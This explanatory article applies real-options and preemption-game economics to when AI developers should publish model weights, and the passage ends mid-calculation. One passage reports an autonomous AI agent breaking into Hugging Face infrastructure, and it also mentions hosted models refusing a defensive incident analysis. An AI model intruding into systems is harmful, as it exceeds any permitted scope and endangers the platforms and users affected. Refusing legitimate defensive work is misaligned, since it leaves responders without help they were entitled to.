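# Rival releases and the value of waiting to publish AI model weights

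## What is the option value of waiting to release model weights?

The option value of waiting to release model weights is the extra value of deciding later, with more information, compared with making the best final choice now. Waiting has this value because a developer that holds back can still publish later but cannot take the weights back once they are published. Economists worked out how to value this kind of wait in the 1970s and 1980s, with forests, canals and factories in mind. Their reasoning also applies to AI models, but it is seriously complicated by the fact that someone else may publish a similar model in the meantime.

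### Open weights and hosted access

Model weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that they determine how the model prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it on new data or remove its safeguards. A model has open weights when anyone can download, run and modify them.

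The alternative is hosted access, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests to the model. The developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. This control is imperfect because users do find ways around hosted safeguards, but the developer can still make changes after release. A developer can also begin with hosted access and publish the weights later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a paper that models the economics of release policy, cites the Chinese company Moonshot, which opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later.

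Withholding weights deprives users of benefits, as a case in Commey's paper shows. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The company's response team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the material contained real exploits. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. Open weights also let users keep sensitive data in-house, adapt a model to their own work and avoid depending on a single supplier.

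A developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them. It can delete its own download page, but copies on other people's disks remain. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a statement by an AI company that publishes weights itself, acknowledges that release is irreversible and proposes monitored hosted access as one of the stages before it. Most other product decisions in AI are easier to undo. *Real Option AI* (2025) models the release schedule of AI firms as a mix of reversible patches and rarer, less reversible pivots. Publishing weights is at the irreversible extreme of that range.

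### How economists value a wait

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, imagine a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor building if the gains from the canal exceed the construction cost and the lost recreation. McDonald and Siegel object that this ignores a difference between the two choices. Building ruins the ecology permanently, whereas a government that waits can change its mind at any time. The benefits should therefore exceed the costs by some margin before the government builds. In the published version of the paper, McDonald and Siegel (1986) report that for reasonable parameter values it is optimal to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

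The asymmetry was already familiar from environmental economics. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not risk-averse. Arrow and Fisher (1974) reached a similar result for wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

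Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated that model in a compact form. A planner may develop a tract of land now or in a second period, and development is permanent. By the second period the planner will know what development is worth. Call that worth B, and to keep things simple set the value of leaving the land alone at zero. The gain from learning before deciding is then

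E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0),

where E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The left-hand term belongs to a planner who sees B and then picks the better course. The right-hand term belongs to one who has to pick on the average. The difference can never be negative, because the informed planner is free to do whatever the uninformed one would have done. Environmental economists call it the quasi-option value.

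Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a numerical example of the same idea. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with even odds, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the factory is worth $1,100, so building now yields a net $300. But the firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. That plan is worth $386 today, even though there is a 50 percent chance that the firm never builds. The flexibility is worth the difference, $86. If the factory cost less than about $642, building now would be better, because the revenue lost by waiting a year would outweigh the protection against a fall in price.

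Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, built a general theory on the similarity between financial options and irreversible choices that can be delayed. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. The developer of an unpublished model has a similar right to release the weights whenever it likes, but only once.

For a wait to have option value, four things must hold:

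- the act is irreversible;
- its outcome is uncertain;
- waiting brings information that could change the decision;
- the opportunity survives the wait.

The OECD's discussion of cost-benefit analysis ties the value of waiting to irreversibility, uncertainty and the chance to learn. The opportunity must also survive the wait, a condition that is easy to forget with a project such as a canal, whose route will usually still be there next year. Pindyck makes this condition explicit, and notes that a firm may be unable to wait if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, observes that a patent or an oil lease can give one firm the secure hold that the owner of a financial option has, but that in most industries no firm can keep the option to invest indefinitely. An AI developer owns its weights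 but has no such hold on a capability, because it cannot stop another laboratory from training a model that does the same things.

### A worked example without rivals

Suppose that publishing a model's weights brings 10 units of benefit beyond what hosted access already provides. The model has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, in which case publication also causes 40 units of harm. A six-month test will reveal whether it is dangerous. The discount rate is 0.35 a year, which Commey uses as an illustrative baseline. None of these inputs is an estimate for a real model.

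| Choice | If safe (0.8) | If dangerous (0.2) | Expected value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then release only if safe | 10, half a year later | 0 | about 6.7 |

Releasing now is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2, so the developer should publish if the choice is now or never. Testing first has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, but half a year later. Continuous discounting multiplies that value by e^(−0.35 × 0.5), or about 0.84, which reduces it to about 6.7. The option value of waiting is 6.7 minus the 2 from the best immediate choice, or about 4.7.

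This is more than twice the value of immediate release, because the test removes a one-in-five chance of losing 30, which is worth 6, while the delay reduces the value by about 1.3. If nobody else published anything, waiting would be better than immediate release for any test shorter than about four years.

The result depends on how much the test reveals and how likely the model is to be dangerous. If the test revealed nothing, waiting would lose about 0.3 by postponing a gain of 2. If it caught half of the dangerous models and passed the rest, the option value would fall to about 2.2, which is still more than immediate release is worth. That case is closer to practice, since Thinking Machines itself calls safety testing an imperfect proxy for what a model can do in the world. If the probability of danger were below about 5 percent, the developer would do better to publish without testing.

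The option value depends on the spread of outcomes as well as the average. If the danger were half as likely but twice as bad, expected harm would still be 8 and immediate release would still be worth 2. But the option value would rise to about 5.6, because a developer that waits would now publish in nine cases out of ten and still avoid the disaster. In *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, Mason and Weeds (2009) say that one of the theory's main lessons for a decision-maker who acts alone is that more uncertainty makes the option more valuable and raises the threshold for acting.

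Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that the environmental economists' quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value are related but different quantities. The quasi-option value takes the delay as given and measures what learning adds to it, which is about 5.0 in this example. Dixit and Pindyck's option value also subtracts the loss from delaying, which gives 4.7. "Option value" here always means this net figure, because a developer deciding whether to wait has to account for that loss too.

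The example also leaves out the possibility that release becomes safer while the developer tests. Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve, for instance because organisations have patched the software it could attack. In that case, waiting reduces the harm itself as well as the uncertainty about it, and the example's figure of 4.7 is too low.

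### Whose payoff, and whose rival

For society, the 10 and the 40 are the benefits and harms to everyone. A developer's payoff consists of its revenue, users and reputation, minus whatever part of the harm comes back to it through lawsuits, regulation or conscience. Commey writes this private payoff as profit minus a share χ of the harm, and the size of χ can determine whether the developer sees any reason to wait.

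A developer that collects the whole benefit of 10 but bears only a tenth of the harm would lose 4 by releasing a dangerous model and still come out 6 ahead. It would publish whatever the test showed, so the test has no value to it, and it would lose about 1.5 by waiting half a year. Society would still gain 4.7 from the same test. With these numbers, the developer has to bear a little over 40 percent of the harm before it prefers to wait. If it bears less than 25 percent, even a free and instant test would not change its decision.

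A developer can also be too slow to publish. Hosted access brings in subscriptions and usage data, and Commey points out that a laboratory that benefits from these, and ignores what outside defenders could have done with the weights, may restrict its model more than society would want. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) models the commercial side of this choice. A firm can open its model permanently and gain from outside improvements, or keep it closed for another period and sell access. In the paper's data on major releases, a lead of ten points (on a 100-point benchmark) over the best existing open model was associated with a drop of 10 to 11 percentage points in the likelihood that the developer would open its own. In the example above, if publication would end hosted sales worth more than 1.5 over the half year, the developer will wait even though it has no use for the test, so a delay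 is weak evidence of caution.

The outsiders who may end the wait also differ. A competing developer builds its own model and decides whether to release the weights. It may also be running tests, and it can respond to what the first developer does or is about to do. A replicator reproduces an existing capability by retraining, by following a published method or by distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. It doesn't need a frontier research programme, and it has no release decision to make until it succeeds. The first developer has some influence over a replicator's speed, because replicators can use hosted access to collect answers for distillation and technical papers to learn the method. It has much less influence over a competitor that already has the staff and computing power to develop the capability alone.

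Weights from another source are comparable if they serve a given user about as well for the capability in question. Commey notes that a model can be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion autonomously. The same rival release may therefore end the value of waiting with respect to one danger but not another.

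## How does the fear of a rival's move shorten the wait?

A rival shortens the wait because the opportunity may be gone by the time the developer has learned enough to use it. The developer in the worked example could test its model for six months because nobody else could publish in the meantime. Once a rival can publish, every month of testing adds to the risk of coming second. Economists have worked out the effect for a rival that arrives at random, a rival that chooses when to move, and many rivals at once. Their models include only the player's private payoff.

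### A rival that arrives at random

McDonald and Siegel allowed for this danger in 1982. In one of their examples, an innovator without a patent is still waiting to launch a product when someone else brings out a better or cheaper version, which makes the first product worthless. In their model, this happens at a constant rate of λ per year and destroys the project's entire value.

The threat of a rival's release has the same effect as a higher discount rate. At a discount rate of r, a dollar due in t years is worth e^(−rt) today. If rivals appear at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability that none has appeared by then is e^(−λt). A dollar that the firm receives only if it is still first is therefore worth e^(−(r+λ)t) today. If r is 5 percent and a rival takes six months to appear on average, λ is 2 and the firm should discount that dollar at 205 percent a year.

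This leads to a rule for when to launch. Suppose that a project costs I and would be worth V if the firm launched it today. V grows at an average rate of μ a year and fluctuates with volatility σ. The firm chooses a threshold V* and launches when V first reaches it. Today that plan is worth

(V* − I) × (V/V*)^β,

where β is the positive root of

½σ²β(β−1) + μβ − (r+λ) = 0.

The first factor is the profit at launch. The second factor reduces that profit for the time V is likely to take to reach the threshold, and for the risk that a rival arrives first. A higher threshold makes the profit larger, but also later and less likely. The best compromise is

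V* = β/(β−1) × I.

The table below uses μ = 0, σ = 0.3 and r = 0.05. Its last column shows what the right to wait is worth when launching the project today would only break even.

| λ per year | Average time until the rival appears | Value at which to launch | Value of the right to wait at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 2.50 × cost | 33% of cost |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 1.52 × cost | 15% of cost |
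| 0.5 | 2 years | 1.33 × cost | 10% of cost |
| 1 | 1 year | 1.23 × cost | 8% of cost |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.16 × cost | 5% of cost |

Even a rival that is five years away on average raises the firm's effective discount rate from 5 to 25 percent, which removes about two-thirds of the margin above cost that the firm would otherwise require before publishing. Further increases in λ, the rival's arrival rate, have less effect.

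The threat of a rival also makes uncertainty a weaker reason to wait. If σ doubles to 0.6, a firm with no rival should wait for a value of 5.4 times cost instead of 2.5. With a rival expected in six months, the same change raises the threshold only from 1.16 to 1.34. Large swings in value are useful to a firm that has time to wait for a good one, but a firm expecting a rival that soon probably doesn't have the time.

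The same correction applies to the developer that wants to test its model for half a year. Without a rival, its plan is worth about 6.7. If λ is 1 and the developer gets nothing when someone else publishes first, the plan is worth 8 × e^(−(0.35+1)×0.5), or about 4.1. The option value of waiting falls from 4.7 to 2.1.

In their survey of this literature, *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010) point out that models with random entry do not explain why competitors enter when they do. This gap matters more when the rival is a laboratory that already has a finished model and is deciding when to release it than when the rival is a replicator.

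### A rival that chooses its moment

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses two rival firms that can each adopt a new technology once. Adoption becomes cheaper the longer a firm waits, but the first to adopt has the technology to itself until the other follows, so each firm also has a reason to hurry.

*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2016) restates the model with three curves. The leader curve, L(t), shows what a firm earns by adopting first at time t if the other firm then follows at its own best date. The follower curve, F(t), shows what that other firm earns. M(t) shows what each firm earns if both adopt at t.

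In one of Steg's numerical cases, a firm earns nothing before it adopts, 0.03 a year while it is the only adopter, and 0.012 a year once both firms have adopted. The interest rate is 2 percent. The cost of adoption starts at 1 and falls by 8 percent a year. These inputs imply the following dates and payoffs, with the payoffs discounted to the start.

| What the firm does | Year of adoption | Payoff |
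|---|---|---|
| Adopts first, certain that nobody will get in ahead of it | 15.0 | 0.358 |
| Adopts second | 26.5 | 0.283 |
| Adopts first when the rival could get in ahead of it | 7.2 | 0.283 |
| Adopts at the same moment as its rival | 7.2 | 0.033 |

If one firm plans to adopt in year 15, its rival can adopt slightly earlier, at almost the same cost, and take the larger payoff. The first firm knows this and would rather move earlier still. Each firm has a reason to undercut the other as long as L is above F. The undercutting stops at 7.2 years because adopting any earlier is so expensive that a firm would do better to come second.

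At that point the leader earns no more than the follower, which Fudenberg and Tirole call rent equalization. The leader loses its advantage of about 0.076 by adopting nearly eight years too early, when the technology is still expensive.

The undercutting depends on the firms' ability to react to each other. Steg notes that preemption does not arise in Reinganum's earlier version of the game, where firms commit to their adoption dates in advance. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms may adopt late and together if the gain from preemption is small enough.

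One firm adopts in year 7.2 and the other waits until year 26.5. Each would accept either role, but both would do very badly if they moved together, because each would pay a high price for a technology it had to share from the start. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, treat the risk of moving at the same time as a central feature of preemption. They show that such games often have no equilibrium in which each player simply picks a date. Fudenberg and Tirole solved the problem by letting the players randomize in a way that coordinates who goes first, while other economists assume a coin toss.

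The same logic applies when the project's value is uncertain. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues model two firms that can enter a new market whose profits fluctuate. With σ = 0.3, r = 0.05 and no drift, a firm without a rival enters when the project is worth 2.5 times its cost. If each firm would earn half of the lone firm's profit once both are in the market, the threat of preemption brings the first entry forward to about 1.6 times cost. If each would earn only a quarter, the first entry comes at about 1.3 times cost. As the second firm's payoff approaches zero, the first entry approaches break-even.

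How much a rival shortens the wait depends mostly on how much profit the developer keeps if it comes second. A strategic rival that leaves the developer half the profit shortens the wait less than one that arrives at random, after five years on average, and takes all of it.

Secrecy slows the race somewhat. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe a model by Lambrecht and Perraudin in which only one firm can win and neither knows the other's costs. Each firm holds out for more than break-even, but for less than it would without a rival. It can risk waiting past break-even because the rival may not be ready. This is probably closer to the position of an AI laboratory, which can rarely be sure how near its competitors are to a release.

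### A worked example with AI releases

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies the preemption game to AI developers. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, but its example is simple enough to check by hand.

Two firms start developing a model at the same time. After t years the quality of a model is 1 − e^(−γt), which rises quickly and then levels off towards 1. With γ = 1, quality reaches 0.63 after one year and 0.86 after two. A firm that releases at time t earns

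e^(−rt) × quality at t × market share.

The first firm to release gets a share α, which is more than half, and the second gets the remaining 1 − α. If they release together, each gets half. Qi leaves safety harms out of this private payoff and counts them only when assessing what would be best for society.

A lone firm should release when the proportional gain in quality from waiting has fallen to the discount rate. That happens after ln((γ+r)/r)/γ years, which is 2.40 years when r = 0.1. The second firm in a two-firm race has the same best date, because nobody is left to preempt it. The first release therefore comes when an early lead is worth as much as second place at 2.40 years:

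e^(−0.1t)(1 − e^(−t)) × α = 0.715 × (1 − α).

The number 0.715 is the discounted quality of a model released at 2.40 years. Solving the equation for different values of α gives these results.

| First mover's share | First release (years) | Quality at first release | Payoff from leading then, or following at 2.40 years | Payoff to each if both release then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
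| 51% | 1.67 | 0.81 | 0.350 | 0.344 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.322 | 0.293 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.286 | 0.238 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.215 | 0.153 |

If the first mover gets 51 percent of the market instead of half, the first release comes almost nine months sooner. This is because releasing a few weeks before the best date lowers a firm's payoff only slightly, so even a slightly larger share is worth it. Each firm then keeps moving its release ahead of the other's until the small losses add up to a large one.

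Part of this effect comes from how Qi divides the market. A firm that is one day ahead gets the same share as a firm that is a year ahead. In practice, a one-day lead would usually be worth much less, so the incentive to undercut would be weaker.

Qi also claims that both firms release at the early date, but the paper's own payoffs contradict this. When the first mover gets 55 percent, each firm earns 0.293 if both release after 1.05 years. A firm that instead lets the other go first and continues development until 2.40 years earns 0.322 with the remaining 45 percent, which is 10 percent more than it earns if both release together. When the first mover gets 60 percent, the follower earns 20 percent more than it would if both released together.

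Qi's first lemma also rules out a joint release before the lone firm's date, because either firm would gain by releasing slightly earlier. Qi's appendix mentions randomization to handle simultaneous moves, but randomization can only settle which firm leads, not make a joint release attractive. So the example actually predicts one early release and one at 2.40 years. That fits Qi's extension to firms of unequal speed, in which the faster firm releases first and the slower one follows at its own best date.

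The example also differs from testing weights for danger, because quality in Qi's main model improves along a known path. A firm that waits gets a better product but learns nothing that could change its decision. The race cuts development time. Qi sketches a version with random progress, in which waiting does have option value, but does not work out release dates for it.

### Several rivals

Qi argues that more competitors always bring the first release forward. In the paper's extension, the leader keeps a share α however many firms there are, and the followers split the rest equally. If α is 55 percent, adding a third firm moves the first release from 1.05 years to about 0.36 years. But this result depends on all followers getting the same share, so that no firm has a reason to race for second place.

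Adding a third firm can lengthen the first firm's wait when entering second is better than entering third. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues report that Bouis, Huisman and Kort studied three firms entering a market one after another and found that the first enters later than it would with only one rival, though still earlier than a monopolist would.

The adoption example shows why if we add a third firm to Steg's figures and assume that each of three adopters earns 0.006 a year. The race to avoid third place brings the second adoption forward from 26.5 years to 20.1. The first adopter then has the technology to itself for less time, so being first is worth less, and the first adoption comes after 10.9 years instead of 7.2.

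Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, show that this effect can be strong enough to make firms move together. If two adopters in the example instead earn 0.025 each, while three still earn 0.006, second place is almost as good as first and far better than third. The first two firms then adopt together after about 7 years, because neither would gain enough from a period alone to justify the higher cost of adopting earlier. With only two firms and the same earnings, the first adoption would come after about 13 years. An extra competitor can therefore delay or hasten the first move, depending on how profits fall with each new entrant.

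Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler confirm that investments never cluster in the two-player version of their game. Qi cites the release of four frontier models within a short period in November 2025 as confirmation that rivals release together. Preemption could produce such a cluster among several laboratories, but Qi's two-firm model does not explain it well.

Other models cover firms that can keep adding capacity in small amounts, as property developers or manufacturers do. Grenadier (2000), in *Option Exercise Games*, argued that a developer with a vacant site should not wait for the large profit margin that the standard theory recommends if others can build nearby first. In a later paper with the same main title, Grenadier (2002) found that, in equilibrium, competing firms invest when net present value is only slightly above zero, which means that competition removes most of the value of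 being able to wait.

Back and Paulsen (2009) objected in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games* that this equilibrium holds only if firms ignore what their rivals do. Each of Grenadier's firms follows an open-loop strategy, an investment plan that responds to demand but not to another firm's unexpected move. Building early is unattractive because the other firms would go on building as planned, even though the market would no longer have room for them.

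Real competitors would notice the new capacity and hold back, so a firm could build early and take the growth its rivals had been waiting for. Back and Paulsen show that when firms can react like this, their best responses can lead to the same outcome as perfect competition, where the option to delay is worth nothing. Their objection undermines Grenadier's equilibrium but strengthens his conclusion about waiting.

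Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, shows that competition between two firms need not eliminate the option value of waiting. If both firms invest whenever the price reaches a fixed level, competition reduces the net present value of every investment to zero, which Steg calls a preemption trap. But the firms can also use a rule under which the price that triggers new investment falls as the larger firm grows. A firm that adds extra capacity today then provokes more investment later, which lowers its own future profits. This deters it from adding the extra capacity and preserves part of the option value. A range of such equilibria exists, and the theory does not determine which one firms will end up in.

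Firms may wait past the point where they first see a profit even when the option to wait is worth nothing. In the zero-profit equilibrium, the trigger price still contains the factor β/(β−1). With σ = 0.3, r = 0.05 and no drift, the price has to reach 2.5 times the level that would cover the cost if it stayed there. Firms wait, although waiting earns them no extra profit, because they know that later investment will stop the price from rising much further but nothing will stop it from falling.

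These capacity models fit a series of AI releases better than a single one. A developer cannot publish a set of weights in small increments, and free weights have no market price that falls as more appear. The argument still applies in part, because an option to wait is worth less to each holder when competitors hold the same option and can act on it first.

### What is the prize for giving weights away?

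All of these models depend on a prize that is smaller for whoever comes second. For a factory or a hosted AI model, the prize is profit, but it is harder to identify when the developer gives the weights away.

Qi assumes that an open release earns no direct revenue but weakens the first-mover advantage in later releases, because users can switch to a free alternative. A trailing developer may accept the lack of direct revenue if it makes its money elsewhere. Qi's example is Meta, which published its Llama models while behind competitors and could still earn from advertising and its other products. Qi predicts that a leading developer that expects such a release will hurry to make money before it happens.

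But Qi's model does not determine when the open developer itself would publish. The developer's release date appears only in the term for direct revenue, which is multiplied by zero. The remaining benefit is a general future value that does not depend on that date. Predicting the timing would require knowing what the developer gains from publishing and how much of that it loses if another developer publishes first.

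Adoption is the closest substitute for market share. Developers may build products around the first good set of weights and stay with it, and makers of software tools may treat its format as a standard. But a user who can download one model for free can usually download the next one too. The first mover's advantage may therefore be small, although the 51 percent case shows that a small advantage can still shorten the wait considerably.

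Attention probably depends more on the order of release, because the first open model with a new capability is news and the second is compared with it. Recruitment is likely to depend on a laboratory's reputation over several releases, so coming second once should do it little harm. A developer that publishes mainly for attention therefore has more reason to fear a rival than one that wants to attract researchers.

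A developer may gain when a rival releases its weights first. If the developer wants free models to weaken a competitor's paid service, another laboratory's weights can do that without any effort from the developer. It then has a second-mover advantage, so the prospect of a rival release is a reason to wait longer.

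## When is it still worth waiting although rivals may move first?

A developer can still benefit from waiting when a rival may release first, if being first gains it little or being second has advantages. It may also learn from what its rivals publish, or from their publishing nothing. Economists built the models below with factories, shops and patents in mind, so whether a release of model weights meets their conditions is a matter of judgement.

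### When both developers prefer to hold back

Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, notes that the outcome Fudenberg and Tirole found, in which firms adopt late and together, is likely when a firm would soon follow a rival that moved first.

The earlier adoption example illustrates this if both firms have an existing business to lose. The costs and the interest rate are unchanged, but each firm now earns 0.01 a year before either adopts, and nothing while only its rival has adopted. A sole adopter earns 0.032 a year, and each firm earns 0.02 once both have adopted.

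After year 20, a firm that saw its rival adopt would follow immediately, so neither can gain a lead. Before year 20 a lead is possible, but the technology is still expensive and the adopter gives up its old income. Going first yields at most 0.70, at about year 19. Each firm gets 0.73 if both keep their old business until year 29 and then adopt together, so both do better by waiting. If a sole adopter earned 0.045 instead of 0.032, going first would yield 0.74. The firms would then no longer wait together, and the first adoption would come before the end of year 3.

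Two laboratories that sell hosted access to finished models are in a similar position. If one published its weights, it would hurt the other's sales and probably its own, and the other could publish in response within days. But holding back works only if each expects the other to hold back, because racing to publish is also an equilibrium. It also requires every party capable of publishing to have sales to protect, since a single replicator with no sales can end the wait for everyone.

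Weeds found that two competitors may even wait longer than a lone firm would. In her model, two firms decide when to start research on a patent that only one can win. Discovery comes at random after a firm starts, and the patent's value fluctuates. Once the patent is valuable enough, if one firm starts, the other follows at once, and each then pays for research with only an even chance of winning. Both therefore prefer to wait until the patent is worth more than a lone firm would require. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one of them begins to sprint.

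Her numerical examples differ only in how much the patent's value fluctuates.

| Patent value at which... | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| a lone firm would break even | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| a lone firm starts | 5.20 | 8.12 |
| the first firm starts if they race | 3.48 | 4.11 |
| both start if they hold back together | 6.80, but each would gain by breaking away | 10.6 |

Weeds also found that firms are more likely to hold back together when discovery is slow. In her model, starting research early only improves a firm's chance of being first, whereas a developer with finished weights can be first as soon as it publishes. Her result is therefore a poor fit for publishing finished weights and better suits the decision to begin an expensive training run.

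*Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* reaches a similar conclusion for two firms that can invest repeatedly and compete on price. If demand is volatile enough, or grows on average almost as fast as the risk-free interest rate, the only equilibrium is for both firms to invest together at the socially optimal date. Fast growth has this effect because firms then lose little by waiting. AI developers also release models repeatedly, but each model loses value as newer ones appear, so market growth may not make up for a delay.

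Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, show that more uncertainty can bring the first investment forward, rather than delay it, when there is a first-mover advantage and each firm's investment affects the value of the other's. A leader that profits when others follow still gains from a rising market after investing, so it gives up less by moving early. A developer that hopes its model's format will become a standard is in this position.

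### When the later release is better or cheaper

A developer that waits has more time to improve its model. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, studied two firms whose products improve until they go on sale. One firm launches early and has the market to itself for a while, and the other launches a better product later. If the later launch earns more, neither firm wants to preempt the other, so the first launches on the date it would have chosen if it had been certain to go first.

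Waiting is still worthwhile only if customers have very different tastes. In the worked example by Dutta and colleagues, customers differ in how much they will pay for quality. The equations imply that the keenest customer must value quality about 30 times as much as the least keen, or firms will again race to release first. Even if customers vary more than that, the later firm earns at most 3.5 percent more than the first. Dutta and colleagues add that the race also returns if the first product locks in its users or if imitation is slow.

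This account fits AI models in that an unpublished model can still improve, while published weights stay as they are. But it assumes each firm launches only once, whereas an AI developer can publish a successor. Because published weights are free, a worse model can hardly compete on price, so a second model probably needs a different attraction, such as running on smaller machines.

Coming second can also cost less. In Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023), *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, the second firm pays less to enter a market because it can learn from the first one's mistakes. If the saving is large, both firms want to follow, but someone has to lead. Each then enters at random, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between entering and waiting. When a follower would enter immediately, that rate is

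(yearly profit after entry − interest on the leader's cost) / cost saved by following.

Suppose entering second reduces the entry cost from 2 to 1, with σ = 0.3, r = 0.05 and no drift. Both firms wait until half of the market would bring in 0.25 a year, the level at which a firm sure of that half would enter. After that, each enters at a rate of (0.25 − 0.10)/1, or 0.15 a year. If demand stays at that level, the market remains empty for another 3.3 years on average.

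A developer that is still training a model can lower its costs by letting a rival publish first, because it can then study the rival model's weights, copy its methods or use its answers for distillation. Once it has finished training, it can no longer save much this way. The leader also has a reason not to publish, because its release would lower its competitors' costs.

Whether it is better to lead or follow can change during the wait. In *Quick or Persistent?*, Steg and Thijssen (2015) imagine two coffee shops with similar franchises that compete away each other's profits. If one switches to a different franchise, both can make money, so each would like the other to pay for the switch. But if the new franchise becomes much more profitable than the old one, both rush to switch. Steg and Thijssen show that the wait always has some probability of ending in such a race. Two laboratories that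 each hope the other will leave the hosted market could likewise end up racing to release their weights if open release became more attractive.

### Doubts about the rival

A firm may also be unsure whether its rival can move first. In Hendricks's main model, the rival may be an imitator, which can copy a technology but never adopts it first. If a firm that can move first lets the usual date for preemption pass, its rival will conclude that the firm is an imitator and stop hurrying. Firms that can move first therefore gain by behaving like imitators. They wait for a time, and then each adopts at a random date unless the other has already moved.

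The length of this truce depends on how much the follower gains when the leader waits. Let T be the time between the usual date for preemption and the date that a firm with a secure lead would choose. If the payoffs from leading and following rise steadily over that time, at rates a and b, nobody moves for

T × q^((a−b)/a).

| Probability that the rival is an imitator | b = 0 | b = half of a | b = 90% of a |
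|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% of T | 10% of T | 63% of T |
| 5% | 5% of T | 22% of T | 74% of T |
| 20% | 20% of T | 45% of T | 85% of T |

Tiny doubts can therefore sustain a long wait, but only if the follower gains nearly as much from the delay as the leader does. In the original adoption example, where firms earn nothing before they adopt, the follower gains nothing when the leader waits, so a 10 percent doubt would delay the earliest adoption only from year 7.2 to about year 7.6. A laboratory with large hosted sales gains while its rival holds back, so doubt should lengthen its wait more than it would for a laboratory with few sales.

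Such doubts are realistic in AI, because a laboratory can judge a rival's abilities from its hosted model but often can't tell whether the rival is willing to publish. A company that never publishes comparable weights first is an imitator in Hendricks's sense, even if its model is better.

A firm that faces an aggressive rival at the start may also become more patient if the early months pass without the rival launching. In *Competitive Real Options under Private Information* (Gorno and Iachan, 2019), each firm sees only its own progress. A rival that was close to launching would probably have done so already, so the delay suggests that it is further behind than the firm had feared.

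Gorno and Iachan also find a limit on how intense steady competition can be. Suppose two equal firms have projects that gain µ in expected value each year, with volatility σ. The rate at which either firm expects to lose cannot settle above µ²/(2σ²). If µ and σ are equal, the limit is 0.5 a year, or an average wait of two years for the rival to launch.

### Learning from a rival's release

A developer that waits can learn from a rival's release without the risk of publishing its own model first. In the worked example of testing before release, a model had a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, and publishing it immediately was worth 2. Suppose the developer bears the full harm but has no useful test of its own, and a rival will publish a very similar model in half a year, which will show at once whether such models are dangerous. If the developer would still get a share s of the benefit of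 10 by publishing second, waiting is worth 8s × 0.84, or about 6.7s, which is more than 2 if s is above 30 percent.

The rival may also be waiting to see what happens when someone else publishes. Hendricks shows that two firms delay too long when a technology may turn out to be bad and each would rather follow than lead. Suppose that s is 0.5 and both developers are in the position just described. Following is then worth 4 and going first is worth 2. Each developer publishes at a rate of 0.35 × 2/(4 − 2), or 0.35 a year, so the first release comes after 1.4 years on average. The expected payoff to each is only 2, which each could have had by publishing on the first day.

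The experiment is also less informative in practice than in this example. A release soon shows how many people want the model and how regulators react to it, but its dangers may take much longer to appear, because attackers need time to adapt the model and investigators may not be able to tell which model they used. A few months without known harm after a rival's release are therefore only weak evidence of safety. The experiment also exposes the public to harm if the first model is dangerous.

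### Learning from a rival's silence

A developer can also learn from the fact that a rival hasn't released. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2021), in *Negative results in science*, consider two firms studying a project of unknown quality, which is either good for both or bad for both. Only the first to launch earns anything. If the project is bad, each firm may discover this privately and drop out without telling the other.

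A firm that could be first has to ask why its rival hasn't launched already. The rival may be slower, but it may also have seen bad evidence and given up. Bobtcheff and colleagues call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize.

Suppose developers A and B are privately testing similar models, which are either both safe or, with probability 0.2, both dangerous. Each test catches half of the dangerous models and never fails a safe one, and a developer whose model fails quietly shelves it. A's model passes, which lowers A's estimate of the probability of danger from 0.20 to 0.11, but B has published nothing.

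Let g be the probability that B would have published by now if its model had passed. B's silence then has a probability of 1 − g if the models are safe and 1 − g/2 if they are dangerous. By Bayes' rule, A's estimate of the danger should be

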